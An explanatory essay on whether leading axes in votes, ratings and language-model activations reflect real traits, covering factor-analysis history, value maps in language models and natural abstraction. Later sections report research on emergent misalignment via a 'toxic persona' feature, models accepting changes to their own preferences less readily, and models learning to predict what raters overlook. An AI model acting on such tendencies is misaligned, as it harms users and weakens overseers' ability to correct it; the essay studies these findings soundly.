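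Real text gives weaker evidence than this, because some words will favour the wrong type. If six in eleven of a type A author's words favour A and the other five favour B, a net lead of twenty words for A takes about 220 words on average. Words on the same subject also overlap as evidence, so twenty words about taxes give less evidence than twenty independent words. And if only one author in a hundred is type A, text that favours A by 38 to 1 raises the probability that the author is type A to just 28%.

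Still, a model that tracks these odds will predict better than one that doesn't, and training rewards better prediction. The odds are also easy to store along a direction. On a logarithmic scale, each word that favours A by 1.2 to 1 adds 0.18 to a running total, which a network can keep as a position on an axis. The activations at the last word are a natural place for this total because, as Li and colleagues point out, they combine information from all the preceding text and the model computes its prediction from them. This makes the success of linear probes unsurprising, though it doesn't prove that a network must store the odds in a form such probes can read.

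The argument applies to any difference between authors that helps prediction. That includes ideology and age, but also whether the text comes from a newspaper or a forum. The argument doesn't imply that any of these will be a leading axis.

An author's type has little effect on any single word. In the six-out-of-eleven example, knowing the type removes only about 0.006 bits of uncertainty per word. Knowing a grammatical fact that predicts an even two-way choice with 90% accuracy removes 0.53 bits, almost 90 times as much. Grammar and topic also affect nearly every word, often strongly. A table of roll-call votes has no grammar, and the choice of columns has already excluded most subjects other than politics, so a political trait can become a leading axis much more easily there than in a language model's activations.

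A language model can perform some tasks almost as well without its leading directions. When Li and colleagues removed the ten largest directions from the activations of OLMo-2-7B, its accuracy on a set of science questions barely changed, from 97.0% to 96.6%. When they kept only those ten, accuracy fell to 15.5%.

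## When a leading axis is not a trait

Calling a large first axis a trait adds the causal claim that people differ in one property that affects all the behaviours. Psychologists have argued about this inference for more than a century, mostly over intelligence tests.

### Spearman's evidence for a single ability

Spearman had better evidence than the size of his first factor. *Bifactor Models for Predicting Criteria by General and Specific Factors* quotes his view that "all branches of intellectual activity have in common one fundamental function". He thought the rest of each score was specific to the test. If he was right, two tests correlate only because both depend on general ability, and their correlation is the product of their loadings. A test's loading is its correlation with general ability. Here are the correlations for four tests with loadings of 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4.

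| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (loading 0.8) | | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| B (0.6) | 0.48 | | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| C (0.5) | 0.40 | 0.30 | | 0.20 |
| D (0.4) | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.20 | |

The columns are proportional because A's correlations with C and D are both a third larger than B's. Spearman's school test results came close to this pattern, and he took it as proof of a general factor.

### Thomson's dice

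In *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor*, Thomson (1916) produced nearly the same pattern with dice. He and his students threw 145 dice for each of 36 imaginary boys. Each boy had scores on ten tests, and each score was the total of a particular subset of his dice. Of the 145 dice, 109 counted towards only one test and 36 towards several, but none counted towards more than five.

If one test uses *n* dice, another uses *m*, and they share *s*, their expected correlation is *s*/√(*nm*). Two of Thomson's tests used 20 and 21 dice and had five in common, which gives 5/√420, or 0.24. The imaginary boys' scores passed Spearman's test for a general factor. Thomson calculated that it would take more than a thousand boys even to begin to distinguish his correlations from those a real general factor would produce.

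Six independent causes, one for each pair of tests, are enough for a smaller version.

| Test | Causes that add up to the score |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 |
| B | 1, 4, 5 |
| C | 2, 4, 6 |
| D | 3, 5, 6 |

If all the causes vary equally, every pair of tests correlates at 1/√(3 × 3), or 0.33. The first axis has a size of 1 + 3 × 0.33 = 2, which is half of the total variance, while the other three axes have a size of 0.67 each. A single ability that accounted for a third of the variation in each test would give the same correlations, even though no cause here affects more than two of the four tests. If all the causes follow bell curves, the two explanations also predict the same distribution of scores, so we could not tell them apart from the scores, however many people took the tests.

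Thomson had arranged the overlaps deliberately, and Spearman objected by comparing the dice to prearranged cards and coins. Thomson later argued more generally that random overlap is enough, and *On the cause of hierarchical order among the correlation coefficients* (1919) treated the question as one of probability. Suppose one test draws each cause in a large pool of *N* with probability *p*, and another draws each with probability *q*. On average the tests use *pN* and *qN* causes and share *pqN*, so they correlate at about *pqN*/√(*pN* × *qN*) = √(*pq*). Tests that draw on 64%, 36%, 25% and 16% of the pool therefore reproduce the table of correlations above.

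Shalizi (2007) simulated the random version in *g, a Statistical Myth* (*g* is the usual symbol for general intelligence). The simulation had 1,000 people, 11 tests and 2,766 independent abilities, only three of which contributed to every test. A single factor accounted for 48% of the variation, and a standard statistical test did not indicate a second. Over a thousand repetitions with new random overlaps, the factor's average share was 29%. Shalizi puts the typical share in real intelligence tests at about a third.

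One factor can easily account for a large share of the variation even without Thomson's model. When Shalizi generated random positive correlations between five variables, one factor accounted for 47% of the variation on average. Test designers also select for this result, because they accept a new intelligence test if it correlates with existing ones. In one of Shalizi's random examples, dropping the variable that fitted worst raised the factor's share from 56% to 68%.

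### Abilities that help one another

A general factor can also appear if separate abilities support each other's growth. Better short-term memory helps a child to develop better strategies, for example, and better strategies make memory more efficient. In 2006 van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, borrowed equations from ecology to model this process, which they call mutualism. Each person has 16 abilities, and each ability has a limit that it would reach on its own. A person's 16 limits are unrelated to one another. While the abilities grow, each one gives every other a small boost, and when growth stops,

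ability = its own limit + 0.05 × (sum of the other 15 abilities)

Solving the 16 equations together gives

ability = (its own limit + 0.2 × sum of all 16 limits) / 1.05

The same sum of limits appears in all of a person's equations, so the abilities correlate at 0.51. Simulations by van der Maas and colleagues produced correlations close to 0.5, and a one-factor model fitted them well.

The sum of each simulated person's limits does help to predict every ability. But two people can have the same sum for different reasons, such as an excellent memory in one and a gift for language in the other. The model also implies that training one ability improves the others, since raising one limit by 1 point raises that ability by 1.14 points and each of the others by 0.19. If the abilities were correlated only because of a shared general ability, improving one specific skill would leave the others unchanged.

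Political opinions could work similarly. Someone who joins a party because of its tax policy may gradually adopt its views on guns and climate. The left–right axis would then result from the links between opinions, with no deeper disposition producing them all.

### The reply from defenders of a common cause

*A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025) argues that Thomson's pool is general ability divided into parts. Every cause in the pool can contribute to any test, and the fraction of the pool that a test draws on plays the same role as its loading. The formula √(*pq*) also has no term for chance, so Thomson was wrong to attribute the pattern to the laws of probability alone.

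This is a good reply to Thomson's stronger claims, but it leaves the problem of inference where it was. Thousands of independent causes are not one cause, even if their total behaves like one, because a drug or a lesson could change some of them and not the rest. The reply also fails for the six-cause example, in which no cause can contribute to every test. (Thomson himself warned in 1916 against concluding that general ability is a fiction. He said only that Spearman's calculations could not decide the matter.)

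Van der Maas and colleagues list several objections from the psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck that use evidence beyond the general pattern of correlations. Some very narrow tests have high loadings, although they should draw on few causes. Repeating digits forwards and backwards seem to need much the same processes, but they correlate only modestly. Shalizi adds that real intelligence tests fail the one-factor test that the simulated ones in Thomson's model pass. These points count against the simplest version of the model. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (2017) nevertheless concludes that the idea is "not easily dismissed", because it seems impossible to make a test that draws on only one process.

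Genetic data give some support to a common cause. *A general dimension of genetic sharing across diverse cognitive traits* (de la Fuente, Davies and colleagues, 2021) analysed seven tests, each taken by between 11,263 and 331,679 people in Britain. One genetic factor accounted for an average of 58% of the genetic variation in the tests, from 9% for reaction time to 95% for a test of connecting symbols in order. Shalizi had already answered a simpler argument from heritability by pointing out that the sum of a person's height and blood fats would also be heritable.

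De la Fuente and colleagues also checked whether individual stretches of DNA affected the seven tests in the proportions expected if they acted through the general factor. Of the 30 stretches linked to the factor, 27 showed no significant departure from those proportions, as a common cause predicts. But the check could easily miss departures, since single stretches of DNA have tiny effects. Mutualism could also produce a similar pattern, because it would spread an effect on one ability to the others. The study makes broad genetic influences more plausible but doesn't show that they all work through one property of the brain.

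### One gradient, several axes

The number of axes can also be misleading. Suppose five legislators differ only in how far left or right they are, and each of four bills splits them at a different point.

| Legislator | Bill 1 | Bill 2 | Bill 3 | Bill 4 | First axis | Second axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 1.95 | 0.87 |
| 2 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 1.20 | −0.33 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | −1.08 |
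| 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1.20 | −0.33 |
| 5 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1.95 | 0.87 |

The first PCA axis accounts for 65% of the variation and the second for 18%. The second axis puts both extremes at one end and the centre at the other, so an analyst might call it "hostility to the establishment". It adds no information, because a legislator's place on the first axis determines their place on the second. It appears because votes flip abruptly at some point along the line, but each PCA axis can only describe a steady change. A model with a cut-off for each bill reproduces all 20 votes with one axis.

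A plot of the two axes is shaped like a horseshoe. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, worked out why this happens. They used a method that turns disagreements between people into distances on a map, and reduced the influence of large distances, which are less reliable. For legislators spaced evenly from 0 to 1, a member at position *x* gets approximately these coordinates, apart from scaling:

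first axis: sin(3.67(*x* − ½))

second axis: cos(6.39(*x* − ½))

Both depend on *x* alone. If the legislators belong to two well-separated parties, the first axis separates the parties, the second orders the members of one party, and the third orders the members of the other. The votes of 401 members of the US House in 2005 fit this description. The second and third axes were almost equal in size (0.0076 and 0.0063) and much smaller than the first (0.132).

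Even the order along the curve was not purely ideological. A liberal campaign group gave the Republicans Mary Bono and Gil Gutknecht the same score. Each took the liberal side on three of the 20 votes the group chose, but never on the same bill. Yet they ranked 248th and 373rd on the curve.

A horseshoe could also have produced the second axis in the ratings of fact-checks on X, and Andreou and Sirivianos measured how much of that axis a simple curve explains. Among active raters, positions on the second axis correlated at 0.26 with the square of positions on the first. The squared positions and raters' leniency together accounted for only 9.6% of the variation in the second axis, so most of it needs another explanation. The arousal axis in language models should be checked in the same way, because one study found emotions arranged in a U shape.

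### The seven cases compared

| What the model predicted | Who chose the items | Leading axis | Status of the trait | Best rival reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes in legislatures | Party leaders, through the agenda | Left–right in the modern US Congress | Ideology leads | Party discipline |
| Film ratings and other records of behaviour | Mostly the users themselves | For films, lowbrow against serious | Sex and age are decodable | Popularity, or genre once the model allows for popularity |
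| Ratings of fact-checks | Note writers and raters | Left–right in most countries | Ideology leads | Whatever divides each country most |
| Neighbouring words, or communities with shared commenters | Writers and commenters | For words, partly frequency | Gender is decodable | Word frequency |
| Ratings or uses of personality adjectives | Psychologists | Good–bad, close to agreeableness | Personality leads among adjectives | Word meaning |
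| Text, with probes for politics and demographics | Researchers, who chose the prompts | Not measured | Ideology is decodable | Word choice and recognition of individuals |
| Text, with PCA on characters or emotions | Researchers, with help from language models | Fantastical–professional; unpleasant–pleasant | Both lead within their lists | The researchers' list |

Traits are the leading axes mainly in data that somebody has already narrowed to a subject such as bills, disputed posts, adjectives for people, characters or emotions. Films, Facebook Likes and ordinary text vary in many more ways, and there traits are usually decodable but not the leading axes.

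### Ranking the tests

Shuffling the data is the weakest of five common tests, since it shows only that an axis is more than noise. Held-out prediction is better because it also measures how much the axis improves prediction, but an axis that tracks a film's popularity would pass easily. Stability over time rules out passing moods and events, but not party membership, which often lasts a whole career.

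Transfer to new topics is a more demanding test, because an axis that only reflects the subject of the original items should fail it. An axis produced by party discipline can still pass, since party leaders give instructions on every subject. An axis produced by abilities that reinforce one another can also pass, and one produced by Thomson's independent causes can pass if the new tests draw on the same pool of causes.

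Intervention is the strongest test because the rival explanations predict different results. Researchers change one supposed cause, or one behaviour, and see which other behaviours change. A dash in the table means that the studies of that case give no clear result for that test.

| Case | Shuffled data | Held-out prediction | Stability over time | New topics or material | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
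| Legislatures | — | — | Passed | Partly passed | Scores moved when some senators changed party or office |
| Films and Likes | — | Passed | — | — | Removing sex and age had unclear effects on accuracy |
| Fact-checks | Passed | Passed | Two camps before and after a rule change | Passed | — |
| Words and communities | — | — | Passed for gender and jobs | Passed for gender | — |
| Personality | — | Passed for invented characters | Passed for four of five language factors | Passed for new adjectives | — |
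| Politics in language models | Passed | Passed | — | Passed for US news outlets, mixed abroad | Passed for opinions, mixed for other tasks |
| Characters and emotions | — | — | — | Failed for characters; valence did better than arousal | Steering works for some character traits |

The lack of a held-out test for Congress matters little, because the model has many votes for each parameter it fits. For fact-checks, the entry under "new topics" refers to the second axis.

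Intervention is easiest in language models, because researchers can change their activations directly. Steering a model this way can show that a political direction affects the text it writes, but not whether one disposition causes people's political opinions. Senators' changes of party or office are closer to the intervention we would want, although nobody assigned them at random.

### Why prediction works either way

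In the six-cause example, the best prediction of a person's score on test D is 0.2 times the sum of their scores on A, B and C, with every score measured from its average. This accounts for 20% of the variation in D. If one general ability produced the correlations instead, the best formula and its accuracy would be the same. Tracking the total therefore helps a model trained to predict scores in both cases, and its training data contains nothing that distinguishes them.

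The same is true of predictions about life outside the tests. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* notes that *g* predicts academic achievement, job performance and health. It also distinguishes a factor that causes test performance from one that results from it. Either kind of factor could predict these outcomes. Shalizi guesses that a score combining IQ, fitness and good looks would predict success in life even better, though nobody would call it a single property.

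The difference appears when something changes only one cause. Suppose a teacher coaches pupils in the skill that tests A and B share, and both scores rise by 3 points. The formula predicts that D will rise by 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 points, but D does not change. If the coaching had improved a general ability, D would have risen too. More records of uncoached pupils would not correct the mistake, because both explanations fit those records equally well.

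## Which traits and values future models will represent

Training rewards a model for any summary of a person that improves its predictions, whether one cause or many lie behind that summary. We can use this to guess which human traits future models will represent. A trait is a good candidate if it affects many of the behaviours a model has to predict, if the people in the training data differ in it, if it leaves traces in the data, and if the model's input doesn't already state it. (The last condition may be why PsyWorld's codes did not track the players' questionnaire scores.)

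Differences between people matter as much as the strength of the trait. Nearly everyone wants to avoid pain, so a model can build that into every prediction without an axis for it. Rare outlooks also tend to lack an axis, because the variance they produce follows the same formula as for the lists of characters, *p*(1 − *p*)*d*². An outlook that one person in a thousand holds must change behaviour about 16 times as much as one that half the population holds to produce an equally large axis.

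| Trait | Why it helps prediction | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Affects vocabulary, subjects and life events | Easy to decode from most data |
| Ideology | Connects opinions on many issues | Leads in political data, decodable elsewhere |
| Religion | Affects family life and moral opinions, and people often state it | Decodable, and may lead in data on moral questions |
| Personality | Slightly affects a great many choices | Decodable with enough data per person |
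| Competence | Affects spelling, reasoning and whether answers are right | Easy to decode, especially from technical work |
| Honesty | Matters when later events confirm or contradict a claim | Decodable where lies come to light |
| Concern for others | Affects advice, tone and how characters treat each other | Decodable, and may lead in data about character |

Studies of votes, Likes and everyday writing support the first four rows, while the last three rest more on argument. The argument for competence is the strongest of the three. If a good mathematician gets 95% of a certain kind of question right and a weak one gets 60%, the good one is (0.95/0.6)⁵, or about 10, times as likely to get five in a row right. A model needs to use that ratio to predict whether the sixth answer will be right.

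Honesty is harder to recover, because a liar whom nobody catches writes much like an honest person. A model may therefore learn to recognise people whom others call dishonest, which is a different trait. Private motives are even harder. If one donor gives out of sympathy and another for reputation, but their recorded gifts and statements are the same, no model can distinguish them using those records. Records of anonymous gifts might reveal the difference. Values that people profess but never act on will be missing from purchases and votes, though a language model can still learn them as things people say.

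### Predicting one opinion from others

If shared traits connect people's opinions, a model should predict a person's opinion better when given some of that person's other opinions. *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues, 2025) compared this information with demographics. The researchers gave nine open models (3 to 14 billion parameters) propositions on which 5,775 Debate.org users had taken a side, and asked which side each user took. Random guessing scores about 50 on their measure.

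| Information about the user | Average score | Best model (Phi-4) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5 | 52.5 |
| Demographics | 56.0 | 60.0 |
| Earlier stances (16 per user on average) | 56.5 | 62.0 |
| Both | 57.8 | 63.5 |

Demographics helped most with politics and religion, where earlier stances added little. Earlier stances helped most with sports and entertainment, where demographics added little. Malone and colleagues conclude that political and religious beliefs are more closely tied to social identity. However, their "demographics" included each user's stated political and religious ideology. Someone listed as agnostic has already revealed a good deal about their view of God, so earlier stances had less left to add. In BehaviorBench, a person's other answers were much more predictive than demographics.

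The scores are low partly because they measure predictions about individuals. Groups are easier to predict because errors in opposite directions cancel. In *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models*, Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues (2026) gave four OpenAI models ten facts about each of 3,880 Czech survey respondents, such as age, district, income and interest in politics. The models estimated how likely each person was to vote for each party in 2021. Added together, the estimates came close to the official result and reproduced the main blocs of parties. But the models' training data ran to at least October 2023, so it probably also included reports of the result.

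### Two maps of human values

Researchers who look for values in language models need a human pattern for comparison. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged basic values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as benevolence (concern for people close to you) and universalism (concern for everyone), have compatible goals, while values on opposite sides, such as benevolence and achievement, tend to conflict. The original circle has ten values and a later version has 19. *Beyond Independent Labels* (2026) reports that studies in many cultures support the structure.

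The other common baseline is a map of countries from the World Values Survey, which has run since the 1980s. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the ten measures behind the map, which include happiness, trust in other people, national pride, the importance of God and attitudes to abortion. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and participation. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), the two axes account for about 71% of the variation between societies, with correlations above 0.9 from one round of the survey to the next. These figures describe national averages, in which most differences between individuals cancel out, so two axes would describe individual people much less well.

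### Looking for Schwartz's circle in language models

Han, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, looked for the circle of values in a language model's activations. They collected the model's answers to real users' questions and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each answer expressed a given value. They took the difference between the average activations for answers with and without the value as that value's direction. They did this both with and without instructing the model to prioritise the value, and kept the direction the two versions shared.

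In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the first two principal components accounted for 72.5% of the variation between the ten directions, compared with 22% for two average components. When Han and colleagues compared the arrangement with Schwartz's four broad groups of values, the fit was about 0.6 to 0.7 out of 1. That is not far above the average of about 0.5 for fitting four random points to the corners of a square when the points can be turned, flipped and rescaled. The arrangement of all ten values also matched the circle better than chance, which is stronger evidence. Even so, the meanings GPT-4o-mini associates with the ten value words could have produced part of the pattern, just as word meanings can produce the axes found among personality adjectives.

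*Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) built a set of values from text written by language models instead of starting from Schwartz's list. It found five factors that also formed a circle.

Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) found a much weaker match in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*. They asked 12 language models and 35 people from 22 countries to rank the same 140 moral statements. The people fell into three groups with different priorities, which the paper calls empathic protection, civic decency, and liberty and accountability. Zheng and colleagues placed the statements in a space based on these three viewpoints and compared it with a space for each model. The correlation between the two spaces was at most 0.37, and the correlation between the distances separating statements was at most 0.18. Newer models did no better. GPT-5.2 scored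 0.19 on the first measure, below GPT-3.5 Turbo's 0.28.

However, the human space reflects disagreements between people, while each model's space reflects differences between ten repeated answers from the same model. Two Qwen models gave the same ranking every time, so they had no space. A low match therefore doesn't show that a model fails to represent how people differ. Comparing average rankings avoids this problem. No model's average ranking correlated above 0.33 with any of the three human viewpoints, and the typical figure was 0.14. Some of this mismatch must be due to the test, because GPT-5.1's rankings under two wordings of the instructions correlated at only 0.10 at one setting and 0.30 at another.

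### Countries on the values map

Language models do better when asked about a particular population. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) asked four models how people in 40 countries would answer the survey's questions. On their version of the map, the average country is 0.40 units from the centre.

| Model | Average distance from latest survey position | Average lag, in survey rounds | Share of real change reproduced |
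|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.153 | 0.67 | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.177 | 0.97 | 45% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.193 | 0.89 | 58% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.238 | 0.69 | 68% |

The last column covers the ten countries whose values had moved steadily in one direction. All four models underestimated this movement. For six countries whose values had reversed direction, the models reproduced the reversal in only 4 of 24 cases. A model trained on decades of text may mix old descriptions of a country with new ones, which would smooth out recent changes.

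The lag is weaker evidence. Daryani and colleagues measured it by asking questions that named no year and finding which survey round was closest to the model's answer. A model can only match the latest round or an earlier one, so random errors also count as lag. Picking one of each country's three or four rounds at random would give an average lag of 1.1 to 1.2 rounds, not far above Claude's 0.97.

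### Representing a value and holding it

Naming a country moved the models' answers by 0.39 to 0.55 units. A model that can answer for both Iran and the Netherlands represents two very different sets of values, but it can't hold both. A model holds a value when that value affects its own choices across many situations. Similarly, a historian can explain the values of medieval knights without living by them.

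Asking a model directly about its values gives unstable results. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) asked twelve models the survey's questions in a neutral, friendly or combative tone. All ten models that answered enough questions fell on the self-expression side of the map, but changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units, comparable to the distance between some countries.

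Nguyen and Ahmad also compared the noise in each model's answers with the differences between models. The noise was larger for 49 of 117 model-question pairs (42%). That share is probably too high, because they added the noise from random sampling to the noise from wording. Independent sources of noise partly cancel, so two standard deviations of 0.6 combine to about 0.85 rather than 1.2. Even so, the noise makes the exact position of any one model hard to trust. In *Value Portrait* (2025), a benchmark that instead asks models to rate replies to real users' questions, most of the 44 models tested favoured benevolence, security and self-direction, and larger models distinguished more sharply between values.

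### Preferences that become more consistent with scale

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue that language models have value systems of their own. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and made each model choose one. They then gave every outcome a utility, a number for how much the model prefers it, with an average μ and a variance σ². The chance that a model prefers *x* to *y* is

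P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ*x* − μ*y*) / √(σ²*x* + σ²*y*))

where Φ is the same curve as in the model of roll-call votes. If the averages are 1.0 and 0.4 and both variances are 0.18, the expression in brackets is 0.6/0.6 = 1, and the model picks *x* 84% of the time.

A model has no consistent ranking if it prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. Random choices would produce such a cycle in a quarter of triples, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. In larger models, utilities also fitted the choices better, and linear probes predicted those utilities from the activations more accurately. When the largest models answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, they chose the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

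The low rate of cycles is weaker evidence of values than it seems, because any fixed ranking avoids cycles, even an alphabetical one. A model that predicts what a typical assistant would say could also be consistent without caring about the outcomes. Larger models understand the outcomes better too, which would make their choices more consistent whether or not they have values. The method also doesn't allow "no preference" as an answer. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question with the options in both orders, so a model that always picks the first option appears indifferent, but this doesn't remove wording effects like those Nguyen and Ahmad found. The choices in open questions are better evidence because they show the same preferences in a different kind of task.

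Some of the models' preferences were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it may deny this preference when asked directly. Larger models also accepted changes to their own preferences less readily.

Different models' preferences became more alike with scale. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that this is because the models' training data overlaps. They also ran PCA on preferences over 150 US policies, including both the models' own preferences and those of more than 30 politicians and party averages that Llama 3.3 70B simulated. The first component ran from left to right, as expected with so many politicians in the data, and most of the language models were close together on the plot.

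Steering is a more direct test of whether a value can affect a model's choices. Han and colleagues found that steering Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by adding the direction for power increased power-seeking in a set of text-based games, while adding the direction for benevolence reduced it.

### When one lesson changes a model's character

The strongest evidence that a general direction of character can govern a model's behaviour is an unintended result of training. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of answers were malicious on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. The effect mostly disappeared when the training data presented the same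 code as material for a security course, so the apparent intention behind the code mattered more than the code itself.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause in GPT-4o's activations. They found that training on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance had the same effect as training on insecure code. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations down into 2.1 million features, and selected those that became more active after the harmful training. Steering with ten of these changed the model's behaviour most. The most powerful feature, which they named "toxic persona", responded most strongly to speech by morally questionable characters in the pretraining text. Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better.

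This fits the forecast about concern for others. Villains in fiction lie, threaten and give cruel advice, so a text predictor benefits from one feature that covers all of these. When later training rewards one kind of bad behaviour, strengthening that feature is an easy way to produce it, but this produces the other kinds too. Training on fewer than 200 examples of secure code reversed most of the change.

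But GPT-4o's character varies along more than a single good–bad axis. The toxic feature led to more illegal recommendations but not to more factual errors, whereas a feature for sarcasm did cause factual errors. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes other features that work in the opposite direction and resemble the assistant end of the assistant axis.

Later work repeated the main result in open models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, steered four of these models, which then gave misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. When they searched a million web documents for text linked to the responsible features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misalignment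 is uneven and a model's activations before the harmful training help predict which questions will bring it out.

Nadaf tested whether the character direction exists before that training by giving Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same answers twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as cautious. Because the answers were identical, any difference in activations came from the description. The differences lay in similar directions across four unrelated subjects, with an overlap of 0.51, compared with 0.0008 for random directions. Removing these directions throughout the harmful training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect.

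An important weakness of this result is that the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour it was being trained on, so blocking the directions may have prevented it from learning much from the harmful data at all. Adding the directions to the untrained model avoids this problem, and the model then gave misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. Nadaf's own training runs did not reproduce the difference between insecure and educational code. Misaligned answers were slightly more common after training on the educational code (4.5 to 8.0%) than on the insecure code (1.8 to 5.2%).

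### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a more general reason to expect AI models to learn human concepts. His natural abstraction hypothesis holds that different learners tend to summarise the world in the same ways, because its structure makes some summaries much more useful than others. If he is right, a powerful model would learn concepts such as "tree" and "promise", and perhaps human values, without being taught them.

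*Natural Latents* (2025) formalizes this idea. A natural latent is a variable that can be recovered from separate parts of the data and that, once known, makes those parts independent of one another. For example, the bias of a coin can be estimated from either of two long series of tosses, and once the bias is known, one series does not help predict the other. A predictor that can pass on only a little information should tend to keep such variables, because they contain what the parts have in common and leave out the rest.

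Ideology in Congress comes close to meeting both conditions, because half of a member's votes would give nearly the same position as the other half. A motive that appears in only one kind of act doesn't meet them. A trait can also meet the conditions without having a single cause. In Thomson's model, each test draws at random on a large pool of abilities. With many such tests, a person's total over the pool would approximately meet both conditions. Learners could therefore converge on a trait that is only a convenient total of many separate causes.

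Agreement between today's language models gives the hypothesis limited support, because the models learn from much the same text. A better test would compare models trained on different kinds of data, such as one trained on people's purchases and another on the same people's conversations.

Even if the hypothesis is true, a model with a concept of human values might not act on it. In his 2020 essay *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth put the chance that ordinary progress in deep learning would lead to aligned AI at about 10%. He is more confident that models will share our concepts of the things people care about than that human values themselves are a natural abstraction.

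One objection is that training usually rewards what people approve of, which differs from what is good. Suppose raters overlook a well-hidden error four times out of five. A model that accurately predicts their approval must predict that they will approve of most answers with hidden errors. It may represent correctness well, but "what raters notice" predicts the reward better. More capable models would make fewer mistakes about what raters notice, so greater ability alone wouldn't solve this. The problem remains even if approval accurately expresses people's preferences. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad argue that aligning AI with human preferences could cause a catastrophe as easily as prevent one, given humanity's moral record.

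Stronger models may also replace familiar concepts with finer ones. Joseph, Williams and Lazer (2026), in *A conceptual framework for ideology beyond the left and right*, argue that a left–right axis hides the many specific ideologies people hold about subjects such as race, gender and climate. Two conservatives may disagree about whether racism is still widespread, and a model with enough data could represent that difference separately from their position on the left–right axis. This would make the model more accurate but harder to summarise in familiar terms.

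Unfamiliar concepts would cause a deeper problem, because there might be no short translation between them and ours. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth gives about 10 to 20% weight to the possibility that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, is basically right to doubt natural abstraction. If Yudkowsky is right, researchers could not reliably find "honesty" or "human welfare" inside a strong model and direct its behaviour towards them.

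### What more capacity changes

A model with more capacity can represent more traits without changing its main axes. In SVD, the best description with 20 numbers per person contains the best one with 10, so the extra numbers only add smaller axes. More data also brings smaller axes above the detection threshold, so a trait that affects only a few behaviours may become decodable. Ideology still explains the most variation in a table of votes, and grammar or topic still explains far more of the variation in a language model's activations than such a trait does.

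Changing the training data is more likely to change the leading axes, as a new list of characters did. If a company trained a model mostly on records of software work, differences in competence would affect more of its predictions than differences in politics. Age and religion might become harder to decode, no matter how large the model was.

Larger models should represent more traits from the bottom of the list, such as narrow political beliefs and less common outlooks, while the order of the top few components stays roughly the same. Researchers could test this by training models of several sizes on the same data, running PCA on each and probing for the same traits. If the top components changed substantially with size alone, the simple account of why traits become axes would be wrong for these models.
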